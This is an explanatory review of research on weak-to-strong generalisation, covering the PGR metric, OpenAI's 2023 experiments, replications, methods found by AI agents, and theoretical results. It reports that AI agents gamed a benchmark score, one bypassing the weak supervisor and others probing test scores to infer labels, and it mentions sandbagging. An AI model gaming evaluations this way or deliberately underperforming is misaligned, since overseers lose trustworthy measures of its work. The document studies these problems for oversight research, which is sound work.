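# Whether chain-of-thought reasoning models can generalise beyond a weak supervisor's abilities

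## The question and how it is measured

Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a capable model, trained on the flawed output of a less capable one, becomes more accurate than that weaker model. Researchers care about it because people may become less capable than the models they supervise. Developers rely heavily on human judgement to steer language models. People write example answers or rate the model's own, and training moves the model towards what they approved. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imagined an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, where no reviewer could reliably judge whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. Human judgement becomes unreliable well before that point. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable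 Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, note that even PhD holders and PhD students can get as many as 40% of sufficiently specialised physics questions wrong, and any training set they labelled would contain those errors.

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI found that models surpassed a weak supervisor on a wide range of tasks, mostly ones where the model gives a label and writes no reasoning. Developers have since turned to models that reason at length before they answer. It is an open question whether those models can also surpass a weak supervisor on problems the supervisor can neither solve nor check. Part of the difficulty is deciding what "surpass" means.

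### A small model in place of a person

The worrying case, in which nobody can check a model's answers, is hard to study because nobody can tell whether the training worked. Burns and colleagues got round this by using a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on half of a dataset, with correct answers, and had it label the other half. This model is the weak supervisor, meaning the less capable model (or person) whose labels, reasoning, judgements or rewards train another model. They then trained a much larger model, the strong student, on those labels, mistakes included. Finally, they trained a fresh copy of the large model on the correct answers. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling. Because the researchers have the correct answers, which they keep from the student, they can score what it learned.

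Training rewards the student for matching its supervisor's labels, so it could learn to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes instead of outperforming it. Whether it does depends largely on the kind of mistakes. If the supervisor mislabels every long question, the error is systematic, and the student could learn the pattern. Errors on a random tenth of the questions are noise with no pattern to copy, so with enough examples the student can still learn the correct rule.

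Burns and colleagues describe two ways in which a small model supervising a large one differs from humans supervising a more capable model, and both probably make the results look better than they would in the real case. First, future models trained on human writing will be very good at predicting what a person would say, so they may copy human mistakes more readily than a large model copies a small model's. Second, the large model's original training text contained examples of people doing tasks much like the test tasks, at human level. An ability that nobody has demonstrated in writing may be harder to bring out.

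### Answering at once and reasoning first

A model can produce a yes-or-no label in a single forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to output with no intermediate text. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when prompted to answer directly. When prompted with worked examples, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. Each written step becomes input for the next, so a problem with more steps can get more computation.

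A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, usually by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The usual form is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model makes its own attempts at a problem, an automatic check accepts or rejects each final answer, for example by comparing it with an answer key, and training makes the accepted attempts more likely. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) instead trains a model to reproduce outputs that someone else supplies.

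Under SFT, the weak supervisor supplies the text that the student imitates, which may be just a label or a whole chain of thought, including any mistakes. Under reinforcement learning, the student works out its own reasoning and the supervisor judges its attempts. If a weak model does this judging instead of a reliable automatic check, some of the rewards will be wrong.

The phrase "weak supervision" is also used more loosely. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) applies it to scarce data, noisy rewards, and proxy rewards that need no outside supervision. A less capable supervisor is one source of a poor training signal, and evidence about the others applies only partly to this one.

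### Three meanings of "beyond the supervisor's abilities"

In the most modest sense, a student generalises beyond its supervisor if it gets more problems right over the whole test. Weak-to-strong generalisation, as usually defined, requires only this. The improvement can come entirely from problems that the supervisor mostly gets right. For example, if a supervisor does long division correctly nine times in ten, a student trained on thousands of its answers may learn long division without the supervisor's occasional mistakes. This is useful, but a more careful version of the supervisor would have done as well.

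A stronger claim is that the student answers correctly where the supervisor cannot. "Cannot" needs some care, since a model that samples its answers will occasionally get lucky. Researchers use a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. If a supervisor solves 2% of a set on one attempt and 5% within 64, the set consists almost wholly of beyond-supervisor problems, which it almost never solves. If it solves 2% on one attempt and 80% within 64, it has the ability and uses it unreliably. (On yes-or-no questions the measure is useless, because a coin would pass nearly everything within a few tosses.)

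The closest published parallel to this split is in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024). In one of its examples, the teacher is a crude sentiment classifier that labels a text positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise gives no label. A student may beat the teacher on texts that contain one of the two words (pseudolabel correction), and may also do well on texts that contain neither (coverage expansion). Coverage expansion is closer to answering where the supervisor cannot, but it isn't quite the same, because a teacher that abstains for lack of confidence might have been right had it answered.

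Some problems that a supervisor cannot solve are still easy for it to check, while others it cannot even check. Many people who could never finish a hard sudoku can verify a completed grid in a minute. Such a supervisor can reward correct answers it could never have produced, so the student gets an accurate signal on exactly the problems that matter. There is no comparable check for a research plan, or for a long argument in a field the supervisor doesn't understand. Its verdict on these may be no better than chance, or may depend on something irrelevant such as fluency.

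The supervisor of a reasoning model can read the model's chain of thought. How much that helps depends on legibility, meaning how well a weaker model or a person can follow and use the written reasoning, and on faithfulness, meaning how far the reasoning supports the answer. A tidy derivation that has little to do with the answer could make a weak checker less accurate. So an experiment on uncheckable problems needs problems that the researchers can grade but the supervisor cannot, even when it can read the student's full solution.

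Evidence for one of these claims does not establish a more demanding one. A student that beats its supervisor on average may still solve no problems beyond the supervisor's ability. Success on problems that are hard to solve but easy to check is also weak evidence that the student can succeed on problems that are hard to check, because the supervisor could give accurate feedback on the easy-to-check ones.

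### Performance gap recovered

The standard measure is performance gap recovered, or PGR, which Burns and colleagues introduced:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student accuracy} - \text{supervisor accuracy}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{supervisor accuracy}}$$

A student no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1, or 100%. PGR is normally an average over the whole test, so it can only provide evidence about the most modest of the three claims.

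In an invented example, a test has 600 ordinary problems and 400 hard ones. The supervisor solves 90% of the ordinary problems and 5% of the hard ones. Two students, X and Y, train on its answers by different methods.

| | Supervisor | Student X | Student Y | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary problems correct (of 600) | 540 | 594 | 558 | 594 |
| Hard problems correct (of 400) | 20 | 20 | 56 | 240 |
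| Overall accuracy | 56% | 61.4% | 61.4% | 83.4% |
| PGR, all problems | 0% | about 20% | about 20% | 100% |
| PGR, hard problems only | 0% | 0% | about 16% | 100% |

Both students score (61.4 − 56) / (83.4 − 56), or about 20%. X improves on its supervisor only by avoiding its mistakes on ordinary problems, where X matches the ceiling. It solves no more hard problems than the supervisor did. Y makes more mistakes than X on ordinary problems but solves 36 more hard ones than the supervisor, which closes (56 − 20) / (240 − 20), or about 16%, of the gap there. Y should interest anyone worried about supervising work they cannot do themselves far more than X, but the 20% score is the same for both.

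PGR also depends on the mix of problems. If every success rate stays the same but the test has 900 ordinary problems and 100 hard ones, the supervisor gets 815 right, the ceiling is 951, and X gets 896. X's PGR rises from 20% to about 60%, though it is the same student and still recovers nothing on the hard problems. Error-cleaning alone would be expected to produce a high PGR on a test that the supervisor mostly passes. To avoid this problem, evaluators can group the problems by how often the supervisor solves them, using attempts made before the student trains, and report PGR for each group.

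The ceiling is the result of one training run by one method, although Burns and colleagues meant it to represent "everything the strong model knows". *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) sets its ceiling by training the same student with reinforcement learning, and calls the resulting ratio Reasoning Gap Recovered. That ratio can exceed 1, because a student that imitated a weak model's reasoning can outscore the copy trained by reinforcement learning. This ceiling is therefore not an upper limit, and scores measured against it are not comparable with scores whose ceiling comes from fine-tuning on correct answers.

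PGR is meaningless when the supervisor scores above the ceiling, and *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats it as invalid then. A narrow gap is nearly as bad. If the supervisor scores 80% and the ceiling is 82%, a one-point change in accuracy changes PGR by 50 points. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) reports test accuracy instead, so readers can at least see the raw numbers.

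### The student before any weak training

PGR uses three accuracies but leaves out a fourth, the student's accuracy before it trained on anything from the supervisor. Without that starting accuracy, we can't credit a gain to the supervisor. Suppose a student scores 61.4% after weak training. Its PGR is about 20% whatever it scored before. If it started at 40%, it gained 21.4 points. If it started at 61.4%, the training added nothing, and if it started at 70%, the training did harm.

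Hase and colleagues built their measure around the missing number. They trained models on easy problems with correct answers and tested them on hard ones, so their set-up has no weak supervisor in it, but the arithmetic transfers. Their Supervision Gap Recovered takes the untrained student as its floor:

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{accuracy after easy training} - \text{untrained accuracy}}{\text{accuracy after hard training} - \text{untrained accuracy}}$$

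If the weakly trained student replaces the one trained on easy data, and the strong ceiling replaces the one trained on hard data, the three cases above come out at about 49%, 0% and −64%. Hase and colleagues chose this floor because, in their experiments, a strong model with no training on the task could greatly outperform a weaker model trained on it.

Burns and colleagues saw this problem in their chess experiments, where some students with much weaker supervisors finished less accurate than the same model without fine-tuning. In a related chess test, they fine-tuned a model on correct answers to easy puzzles only. Its average accuracy rose above its level before fine-tuning, but its accuracy on hard puzzles stayed level or fell slightly, so student X's pattern also occurs in real data.

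Measuring the untrained student fairly takes some effort. A model that has had only its initial training has learned to continue text, and may fail a question because it doesn't answer it. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* reports a notably poor score for an untrained model and takes it as a sign that training had not yet brought out the model's abilities. That may well be right, but a careless prompt would also lower the score and make the supervisor look more useful than it was. Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a heavily optimised prompt for the untrained baseline in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which is safer. A model could also score poorly by sandbagging, which means deliberately giving worse answers than it can.

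Even a fair before-and-after comparison can overstate the supervisor's contribution. *Zero-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) improved strong models without a weak supervisor. The method starts from random or invalid labels and refines the model's answers over several rounds. On two larger models, it beat plain prompting and came close to prompting with correctly labelled examples. Some of the gain in a weak-to-strong experiment could likewise come from practice with the task's format. Running the same training with uninformative labels would show how much.

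A high PGR does not show that the student learned from its weak supervisor, because the formula does not depend on whether the student used the supervisor at all. Wen and colleagues set nine AI agents to raise PGR on yes-or-no classification tasks. On chat preferences, the agents reached 0.97, while two of the researchers had reached 0.23 by tuning earlier methods. On a mathematics task, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), one agent raised its score without using the weak supervisor, by having the strong model always choose the most common answer to each problem, which was usually correct. The researchers caught this and disqualified the entry, but they had to read the method to do so.

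*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) compares the weakly trained student with a more practical baseline, the same strong model fine-tuned on whatever small set of correct labels is available. If this baseline performs better, the weak supervisor was not worth using.

### Elicitation and new ability

Comparison with the untrained student also matters because a student can outperform its supervisor without having learned to do anything new. Elicitation brings out an ability the student already has, whereas teaching a new ability enables the student to solve problems it could not have solved before with any reasonable prompt or number of attempts.

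Weak-to-strong research began with the hope that a weak supervisor could elicit abilities the strong model already had. Burns and colleagues argued that a model able to write complicated code should, intuitively, also be able to tell whether the code does what the user asked, so the supervisor need only get it to apply that ability. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement accompanying the paper, likewise described drawing out latent knowledge instead of teaching tasks from scratch. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) builds this idea into its method, stressing that efforts to improve weak supervision should first check whether the strong model already has the correct answer.

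Elicitation would be enough for many purposes. Somebody who wants a reliable review of code they can't read only needs the model to use a skill it already has. But elicitation can't take a model beyond its existing abilities, and researchers dispute whether even reinforcement learning with accurate rewards adds new ones.

Testing the untrained model on Student Y's 36 extra hard problems could help show whether weak training elicited an existing ability or created a new one. If the untrained model solved each problem at least once in a hundred attempts, weak training made a rare success common, and elicitation is the natural explanation. If it never solved them, new ability becomes more plausible, though a better prompt or another thousand attempts might still produce a solution.

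Chain of thought complicates the comparison, because a model that writes out its reasoning can reach answers it would miss in a single forward pass, even if the network is unchanged. Training might therefore improve a student's results on hard problems merely by getting it to write more before answering, regardless of how good the supervisor's reasoning was. The untrained student should be allowed to reason at the same length as the trained one, and given as many attempts as is practical.

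## Experiments in which the student only predicts labels

The question about weak supervisors comes from experiments that Burns and colleagues published in December 2023. Their models belonged to the GPT-4 family and had only gone through pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to continue text. They had no training in following instructions or reasoning at length. Pretraining the largest model took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest, so the researchers could pair a supervisor with a student that was slightly or vastly more capable. The "GPT-2-level" supervisor in their results is one of the small models in this family, not the GPT-2 that OpenAI had released earlier.

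They tried three kinds of task. For the first, they turned 22 public language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, into yes-or-no questions. A multiple-choice science question became several questions, each asking whether one answer was right. They balanced the datasets so that guessing would score 50%. They also replaced the part of the network that picks the next word with one that outputs a probability for each label, so the student could not write anything before answering. The supervisor's labels were also probabilities, so they could reflect its uncertainty.

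The second task was chess puzzles. The model read the moves of a game up to the puzzle position and had to write the best next move. The pretraining data had included games between fairly strong players, who did not always play the best move. This was the only task on which the student wrote its answer as text, but the answer was a single move with no reasoning before it.

The third task was reward modelling. A reward model scores an assistant's possible replies, and developers then use reinforcement learning to train the assistant towards high-scoring replies. The student read a conversation and two replies, taken from the data OpenAI used for ChatGPT, and had to predict which reply people had preferred. Burns and colleagues measured how often it chose correctly, but did not study the reinforcement learning step. That step reinforces whatever replies score highly, and a reward model that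 is usually right can still give its highest scores to bad replies. One question they left for later work was whether reward models trained on weak labels would remain reliable when an assistant was trained against them.

### How much plain fine-tuning recovered

Students trained on weak labels with no special method beat their supervisors in almost every pairing, but how much they improved depended heavily on the task. On the language datasets, the PGR was above 20% even when the student used many orders of magnitude more computing power than its supervisor, and it was often above 50% for the largest students. In chess, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when the gap between the two models was small. In reward modelling, it was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%, even for small gaps.

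With the same supervisor, larger students recovered more of the gap on the language tasks but less of it in chess. If models keep getting further ahead of the people who supervise them, how recovery changes with student size matters more than any single score. Reward modelling is the closest of the three tasks to how developers train assistants, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to models far more capable than people unless the methods improve.

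The language results were probably better partly because large models could nearly do those tasks already. On seven of the datasets, the researchers put five correctly labelled examples in the prompt and did no training. Most model sizes did badly, but on many of the tasks the largest models did almost as well as versions fine-tuned on correct labels. A supervisor of such a model needs to do little more than indicate what the task is.

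Another experiment suggests that a student trained on weak labels holds more information about the correct answers than its own predictions show. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on correct labels. The probe averaged 72% accuracy on the original model and 78% on a model that had first been trained on weak labels. The latter was noticeably more accurate than the weakly trained student's own answers. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. A weak supervisor couldn't use this method directly because the probe needs correct labels, but the result suggests that some of the lost accuracy is recoverable.

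### Methods that recovered more

The largest improvement came from the auxiliary confidence loss. In plain fine-tuning, training moves the student's prediction towards the supervisor's label. The confidence loss moves it towards a mixture of that label and the student's own current guess:

$$L = \text{CE}\big(f(x),\ (1-\alpha)\, f_w(x) + \alpha\, \hat{f}_t(x)\big)$$

Here CE is cross-entropy, which grows as a prediction moves away from its target. The student's probability of "yes" is $f(x)$, the supervisor's is $f_w(x)$, and $\hat{f}_t(x)$ is $f(x)$ rounded to 0 or 1. The weight $\alpha$ rises from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, so the supervisor's labels count most at the beginning.

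Suppose the supervisor puts the chance of "yes" at 30% and the student puts it at 90%. Plain fine-tuning moves the student towards 30%. With $\alpha$ at 0.75, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 83%, so the student still answers "yes". The student can therefore disagree with its supervisor when it is confident, while the weak labels still influence it when it is unsure.

The confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% in the hardest language setting, which paired the smallest supervisor with the largest student. It did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students. It also failed to help, or reduced performance, on some datasets where the gap was small or where larger models did worse even with correct labels. When they announced the work, Burns and colleagues acknowledged that the method still failed on ChatGPT preference data.

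To stop the student from drifting towards the same answer every time, the researchers set the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch counted as "yes". They could do this because they had balanced the datasets, and they note that it is practical only when there are few possible labels. This limitation matters for reasoning models, because the threshold has no obvious equivalent for a page of mathematics. The confidence loss also strengthens whatever the student already predicts, so it should help most where those predictions are mostly right.

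In chess, plain fine-tuning worked when the gap between supervisor and student was small but failed when it was large, so Burns and colleagues used bootstrapping to split a large gap into several steps. The small model labelled puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which labelled fresh puzzles for the next, with two intermediate sizes before the final student. PGR rose, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept increasing with model size instead of levelling off as before. In preliminary runs, bootstrapping gave only small improvements on the language tasks and none on reward modelling. Smaller steps had little room to help on those tasks because PGR had not fallen as the gap widened.

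For reward modelling, the researchers first fine-tuned the student on the text of the conversations and replies, ignoring which reply people had preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, even when the ceiling model had the same extra training. However, people or stronger models may have written some of the replies, so the text could have helped the student in ways a weak supervisor could not.

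Most of the other methods they tried did little. These included stronger regularisation (penalties that discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely), loss functions designed for noisy labels, and training the student to give the same answer when a question was rephrased. The researchers did not tune these methods carefully, so the failures are only weak evidence that the methods don't work. The successes are somewhat better supported. The researchers checked their methods against correct answers many times during development, which risks fitting the methods to the test data, but they left GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of those checks.

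### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

Burns and colleagues found that students copy some of their supervisors' errors. In reward modelling, when the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's true accuracy rose at first but began to fall before it had finished one pass through the training data. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so it was learning to predict the supervisor's mistakes on new examples rather than memorising repeated ones.

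On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 points compared with training to the end, but finding that moment requires the correct answers. A real supervisor could instead stop when the student best matched held-out weak labels, which raised PGR by only about 5 points.

The researchers also measured student-supervisor agreement, the share of test questions on which the two give the same answer. On a yes-or-no test, a perfect student would agree with its supervisor only when the supervisor is right, so agreement would equal the supervisor's accuracy. With plain fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which can only happen if the student makes some of the same errors. The confidence loss reduced agreement, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes.

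Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did. This was surprising, because the training was the same and a larger model has more capacity to fit its labels. On a yes-or-no question, a student that doesn't copy a wrong label must give the right answer, so the larger students correctly answered more of the questions that their supervisors had missed. This is encouraging for the claim that a student can succeed where its supervisor cannot. But a supervisor may miss a question that it would normally get right, and these results don't distinguish such questions from those beyond the supervisor's abilities.

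In a simplified test of how much the kind of error matters, Burns and colleagues compared two equally accurate sets of weak labels for science questions. The student barely improved on labels from a supervisor it could reproduce exactly, but did much better than labels with random errors. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives a mathematical version of this result for simple linear students, which inherit only the errors they can represent.

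In a more extreme test, Burns and colleagues added a note to every question giving the supervisor's answer, so the student could easily imitate the supervisor by reading the note. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss, which had been the best method on the language tasks.

This result strengthens the concern, called imitation saliency, that future models will copy human mistakes more readily. Pretraining had not taught these students to predict the outputs of small language models, so the tendency of larger students to copy less could reverse when the supervisor is human.

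Their other concern is pretraining leakage, in which students benefit from having seen similar tasks in pretraining. To test whether the effect survives without it, they used image models pretrained on unlabelled images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with 56.6% accuracy. The better of two students reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of about 42%. Students can therefore beat a supervisor at a classification task for which they saw no labels in pretraining. But recognising objects takes no written reasoning, so the result is only weak evidence about whether a long chain of reasoning would be as easy to elicit.

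### Replication and newer methods

EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with openly available models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B (0.5 billion parameters) as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B (8 billion) as the student. It used 25 datasets, mostly those of Burns and colleagues, and excluded four on which every model was nearly perfect. PGR was positive on all 21 remaining datasets. The basic effect therefore does not require OpenAI's private models, or a student and supervisor from the same family.

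Attempts to improve on ordinary training with weak labels mostly failed. In one, the trained student relabelled its own training data and a fresh copy of the model learned from the new labels, but two rounds of this brought no consistent gain. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, a 2025 theoretical paper, offers one possible reason. In its theoretical model, training on weak labels and refining them both give biased estimates of the right answer. EleutherAI also used probes on the student's activations to predict answers, to discard suspicious labels and to replace weak labels altogether. All three methods did worse overall than ordinary training with weak labels, although some did better on particular datasets.

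The confidence loss had the best record of the modified methods, beating ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but its average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another). This does not clearly contradict the earlier result, because Burns and colleagues found large benefits only across wide gaps between supervisor and student, and EleutherAI estimated that its pair of models fell in a range where the original experiments showed little effect.

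EleutherAI suggested that ordinary weak training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. If so, where a student remains below its ceiling, the correct labels must have taught the ceiling model something new. An equally simple explanation is that the methods were not good enough. The group also noted that results varied so much between datasets that developers would need a reliable way to check how a student had generalised, which a weak supervisor cannot provide.

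Students can do worse than their supervisors, even on classification. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes classifiers that select text to remove from a model's pretraining data. Strong classifiers that labelled individual tokens (words or pieces of words) improved on the weaker classifiers that had supplied their training labels, but strong classifiers that labelled whole documents were consistently worse than their weak counterparts. This may be because the document classifiers had much less to learn from, since a document contains many tokens but gets only one label.

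Several newer methods try to identify which weak labels are reliable. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* uses a classifier to predict whether the student knows the answer to a question. If the classifier predicts that it does, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on a weak label smoothed using similar examples. The method improved generalisation when Qwen-1.8B supervised Qwen-14B. The supervisor's accuracy was between 79% and 84%, and the ceiling was between 90% and 93%. Because the supervisor was already this accurate, these tests mostly measure how well a student can correct occasional mistakes.

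*Trust Functions* (2026) deals with less accurate supervisors, which scored 43.1 and 52.6 before their students trained. Burns and colleagues had tried keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when labels were around 60% accurate but stopped helping at 70% to 80%. A trust function is a small network that instead uses the supervisor's internal activations to predict whether each label is correct. The student then trains on the labels with the highest scores. Training the trust function requires a separate set of examples with known correct answers. If nobody can solve the hardest problems, that set will consist of easier ones, and the trust function must itself generalise from easy problems to hard ones.

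### Methods found by AI agents

The highest scores come from the 2026 experiment in which Wen and colleagues had AI agents search for better methods. The agents, copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran experiments in parallel, shared their findings on a forum, and worked for a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which had only been pretrained. The agents developed their methods on chat preferences, where their best PGR was 0.97.

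One of their better methods, with a PGR of 0.93, relies heavily on information already inside the student. It first uses unlabelled examples to look for a direction in the student's activations that separates true answers from false ones. This leaves unclear which end of the direction means "true", so the method picks the end that agrees with most of the weak labels. It then trains the student mainly on examples where the activations and the weak label agree. Finally, it adjusts the student to give confident preferences that don't depend on the order of the two replies. Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong on each example and combines this with the student's initial prediction to produce corrected labels.

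A much simpler method trained the student on the half of the examples about which the supervisor was most confident, and then on all of them. It reached 0.68, roughly three times the best result that two researchers had obtained in a week of tuning. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, which is data used to tune a method. Some agents tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. Others worked out the correct label for an example by changing that one prediction and checking whether the PGR rose. The scores on chat preferences therefore probably overestimate how well the methods would do on fresh data.

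Results on new tasks are better evidence. Wen and colleagues took two methods from the chat experiments and applied them to mathematics and code, adjusting only numerical settings. According to Anthropic, the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human-tuned result for code. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. Wen and colleagues found that it failed there because it depends on the student's untrained predictions, which were much less accurate for code. In both subjects the student only had to judge whether a given solution was correct, so neither test shows that it could produce a better solution of its own.

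The gains did not carry over to a larger model. Wen and colleagues tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. Accuracy rose by half a point, which could be due to chance. Anthropic describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical account, the method tested was the one that had scored 0.78, so the strongest methods may still be untested at that scale.

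Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit Sonnet 4's knowledge. The method starts from the student's preference between the replies in each pair, which they obtained by making the model answer "A" or "B" in a single token. These preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The team had not tried letting the model write out its reasoning before choosing.

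## Mathematical theory of learning from a weaker teacher

Since 2024, theorists have proved that, under certain conditions, a student trained to agree with its supervisor will be more accurate than the supervisor. Their main results cover students that give a single label or number for each input. The assumptions still matter for reasoning models, because a chain of thought would have to satisfy similar ones for the same explanation to apply.

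### Errors the student cannot represent

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied students that predict a number, such as a property of a molecule. They measured the distance between two models as the squared difference between their predictions, averaged over all inputs. A model's error is its distance from the truth, and disagreement is the distance between student and supervisor. They proved that

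$$\text{student error} \le \text{supervisor error} - \text{disagreement}$$

The student therefore improves on its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree.

An example with two inputs shows why. A model's predictions on the two inputs are a pair of numbers, so we can draw each model as a point in the plane. Suppose the correct predictions are (1, 0) and the supervisor's are (1.5, 2). The student can only represent points on the horizontal axis, which means that it always predicts 0 for the second input. Training moves it to the point on that axis nearest to the supervisor, which is (1.5, 0). Adding up the squared differences (averaging would halve every number) gives:

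- supervisor error: 0.5² + 2² = 4.25
- disagreement: 2² = 4
- student error: 0.5² = 0.25, which equals 4.25 − 4

The student copied the error of 0.5 on the first input but not the error of 2 on the second, because it could represent only the first error. Li and Cai found the same pattern in linear students.

The theorem assumes nothing about the supervisor's errors, but it requires that the student can represent the true function and that training finds the best possible fit to the supervisor's labels. The set of functions the student can represent must also be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. The set is convex when training adjusts only the last linear layer of a network, but generally not when it adjusts the whole network.

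Small changes to the example show what happens when these assumptions fail. If the student could also represent the isolated point (1.5, 3), the set would no longer be convex. The student would move to that point because it is closer to the supervisor than any point on the axis. Its error would then be 0.25 + 9 = 9.25, more than twice the supervisor's. If the student could represent every point in the plane, it would copy the supervisor exactly and have the same error.

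Now suppose that the student is limited to the axis again, but the truth is (1, 2). The student still moves to (1.5, 0) and still disagrees with its supervisor by 4. Its error is now 4.25 and the supervisor's is only 0.25, because the student has discarded the second coordinate, which the supervisor had right. Developers can measure disagreement without knowing the correct answers, but they can't tell from disagreement alone whether the student is better or worse than its supervisor. Charikar and colleagues also proved a version of the result for students that can only approximate the truth, with an extra error term that grows as the approximation gets worse.

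In their experiments on synthetic data and molecular properties, the student's gain was close to its disagreement with the supervisor. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification with cross-entropy, the usual loss for training language models. It also weakened the convexity assumption by letting the student be a mixture of several strong models. This adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

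### Mistakes with correctly labelled neighbours

Lang and colleagues explain how a student can correct its supervisor's wrong labels if it tends to label similar inputs the same way. Suppose a supervisor mislabels one film review but correctly labels most paraphrases of it. A student that gives the review and its paraphrases the same label can't copy the mistake without also getting the paraphrases wrong, so it fits the training labels better overall by correcting the mistake.

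In their theorem, the paraphrases are the review's neighbours, and a student is robust at an input if it gives all the neighbours the same label. A number called expansion, *c*, measures how well the correct labels connect to the wrong ones. If a sizeable group makes up 50% of the correctly labelled inputs, for example, its neighbours must include more than *c* × 50% of the mislabelled ones. For a student that is robust everywhere, and a supervisor that mislabels a share α of the inputs in some class,

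$$\text{student error} \le \text{disagreement} + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

Disagreement here is the share of inputs on which the student's label differs from the supervisor's. Suppose the supervisor mislabels 20% of the inputs, the student disagrees with it on 20%, and *c* is 0.8. Without the theorem, the student's error might be as high as 40%, because every disagreement could be a new mistake. The theorem limits it to 20% + 20% × (1 − 1.2) = 16%, which is lower than the supervisor's error.

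Another theorem deals with coverage expansion, where the student does well on inputs that the supervisor left unlabelled. The result holds when these inputs have enough labelled neighbours, with a regular mix of correct and incorrect labels, and the student is robust on most of the unlabelled inputs.

Lang and colleagues tested both theorems on film reviews, with the crude rule based on "incredible" and "horrible" as the supervisor. The student was a simple classifier that used the internal representations of a pretrained text model. They found neighbours by paraphrasing reviews, and estimated *c* because calculating it exactly is intractable.

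| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated expansion, *c* | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Rule's error on reviews it labelled | 11% | 33% |
| Limit on student's error from the theorem | 5% | 37% |
| Student's error on the same reviews | 4% | 35% |
| Student's error on unlabelled reviews | 16% | 29% |

The theorem correctly predicted an improvement on negative reviews. On positive reviews, its upper limit on the student's error was higher than the rule's own error, so it did not predict an improvement, and the student did slightly worse than the rule. On the unlabelled reviews, the student was much better than chance for both classes. A less capable student might have learned nothing about these reviews. For example, a classifier that only counts words can reproduce the rule perfectly by giving weight only to "incredible" and "horrible".

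The label-correction theorem requires the supervisor to be right more than half the time in each class. The supervisor is almost always wrong on problems beyond its abilities, so the theorem can't apply to a set of only such problems. They would need to have easier neighbours that the supervisor had labelled correctly. The theorem on unlabelled inputs looks more promising, but it requires the supervisor to leave the problems it can't solve unlabelled, and in most weak-to-strong experiments the supervisor labels everything.

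### Labels that are barely better than guesses

Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, proved that a student can approach perfect accuracy on yes-or-no questions even when its supervisor's labels are almost random. The student and supervisor are both linear classifiers with very many features. The supervisor learns from a small set of correct labels, and its accuracy approaches 50% as the problem gets larger. It then labels a much larger set for the student, which fits every label, including the wrong ones.

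The student succeeds because the labels still lean very slightly towards the truth. Its features make the true pattern more prominent than the supervisor's features do, so the slight lean adds up over many examples. The mistakes spread thinly over a huge number of other features and have little effect on new predictions. The student's accuracy on new examples is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}}\right)$$

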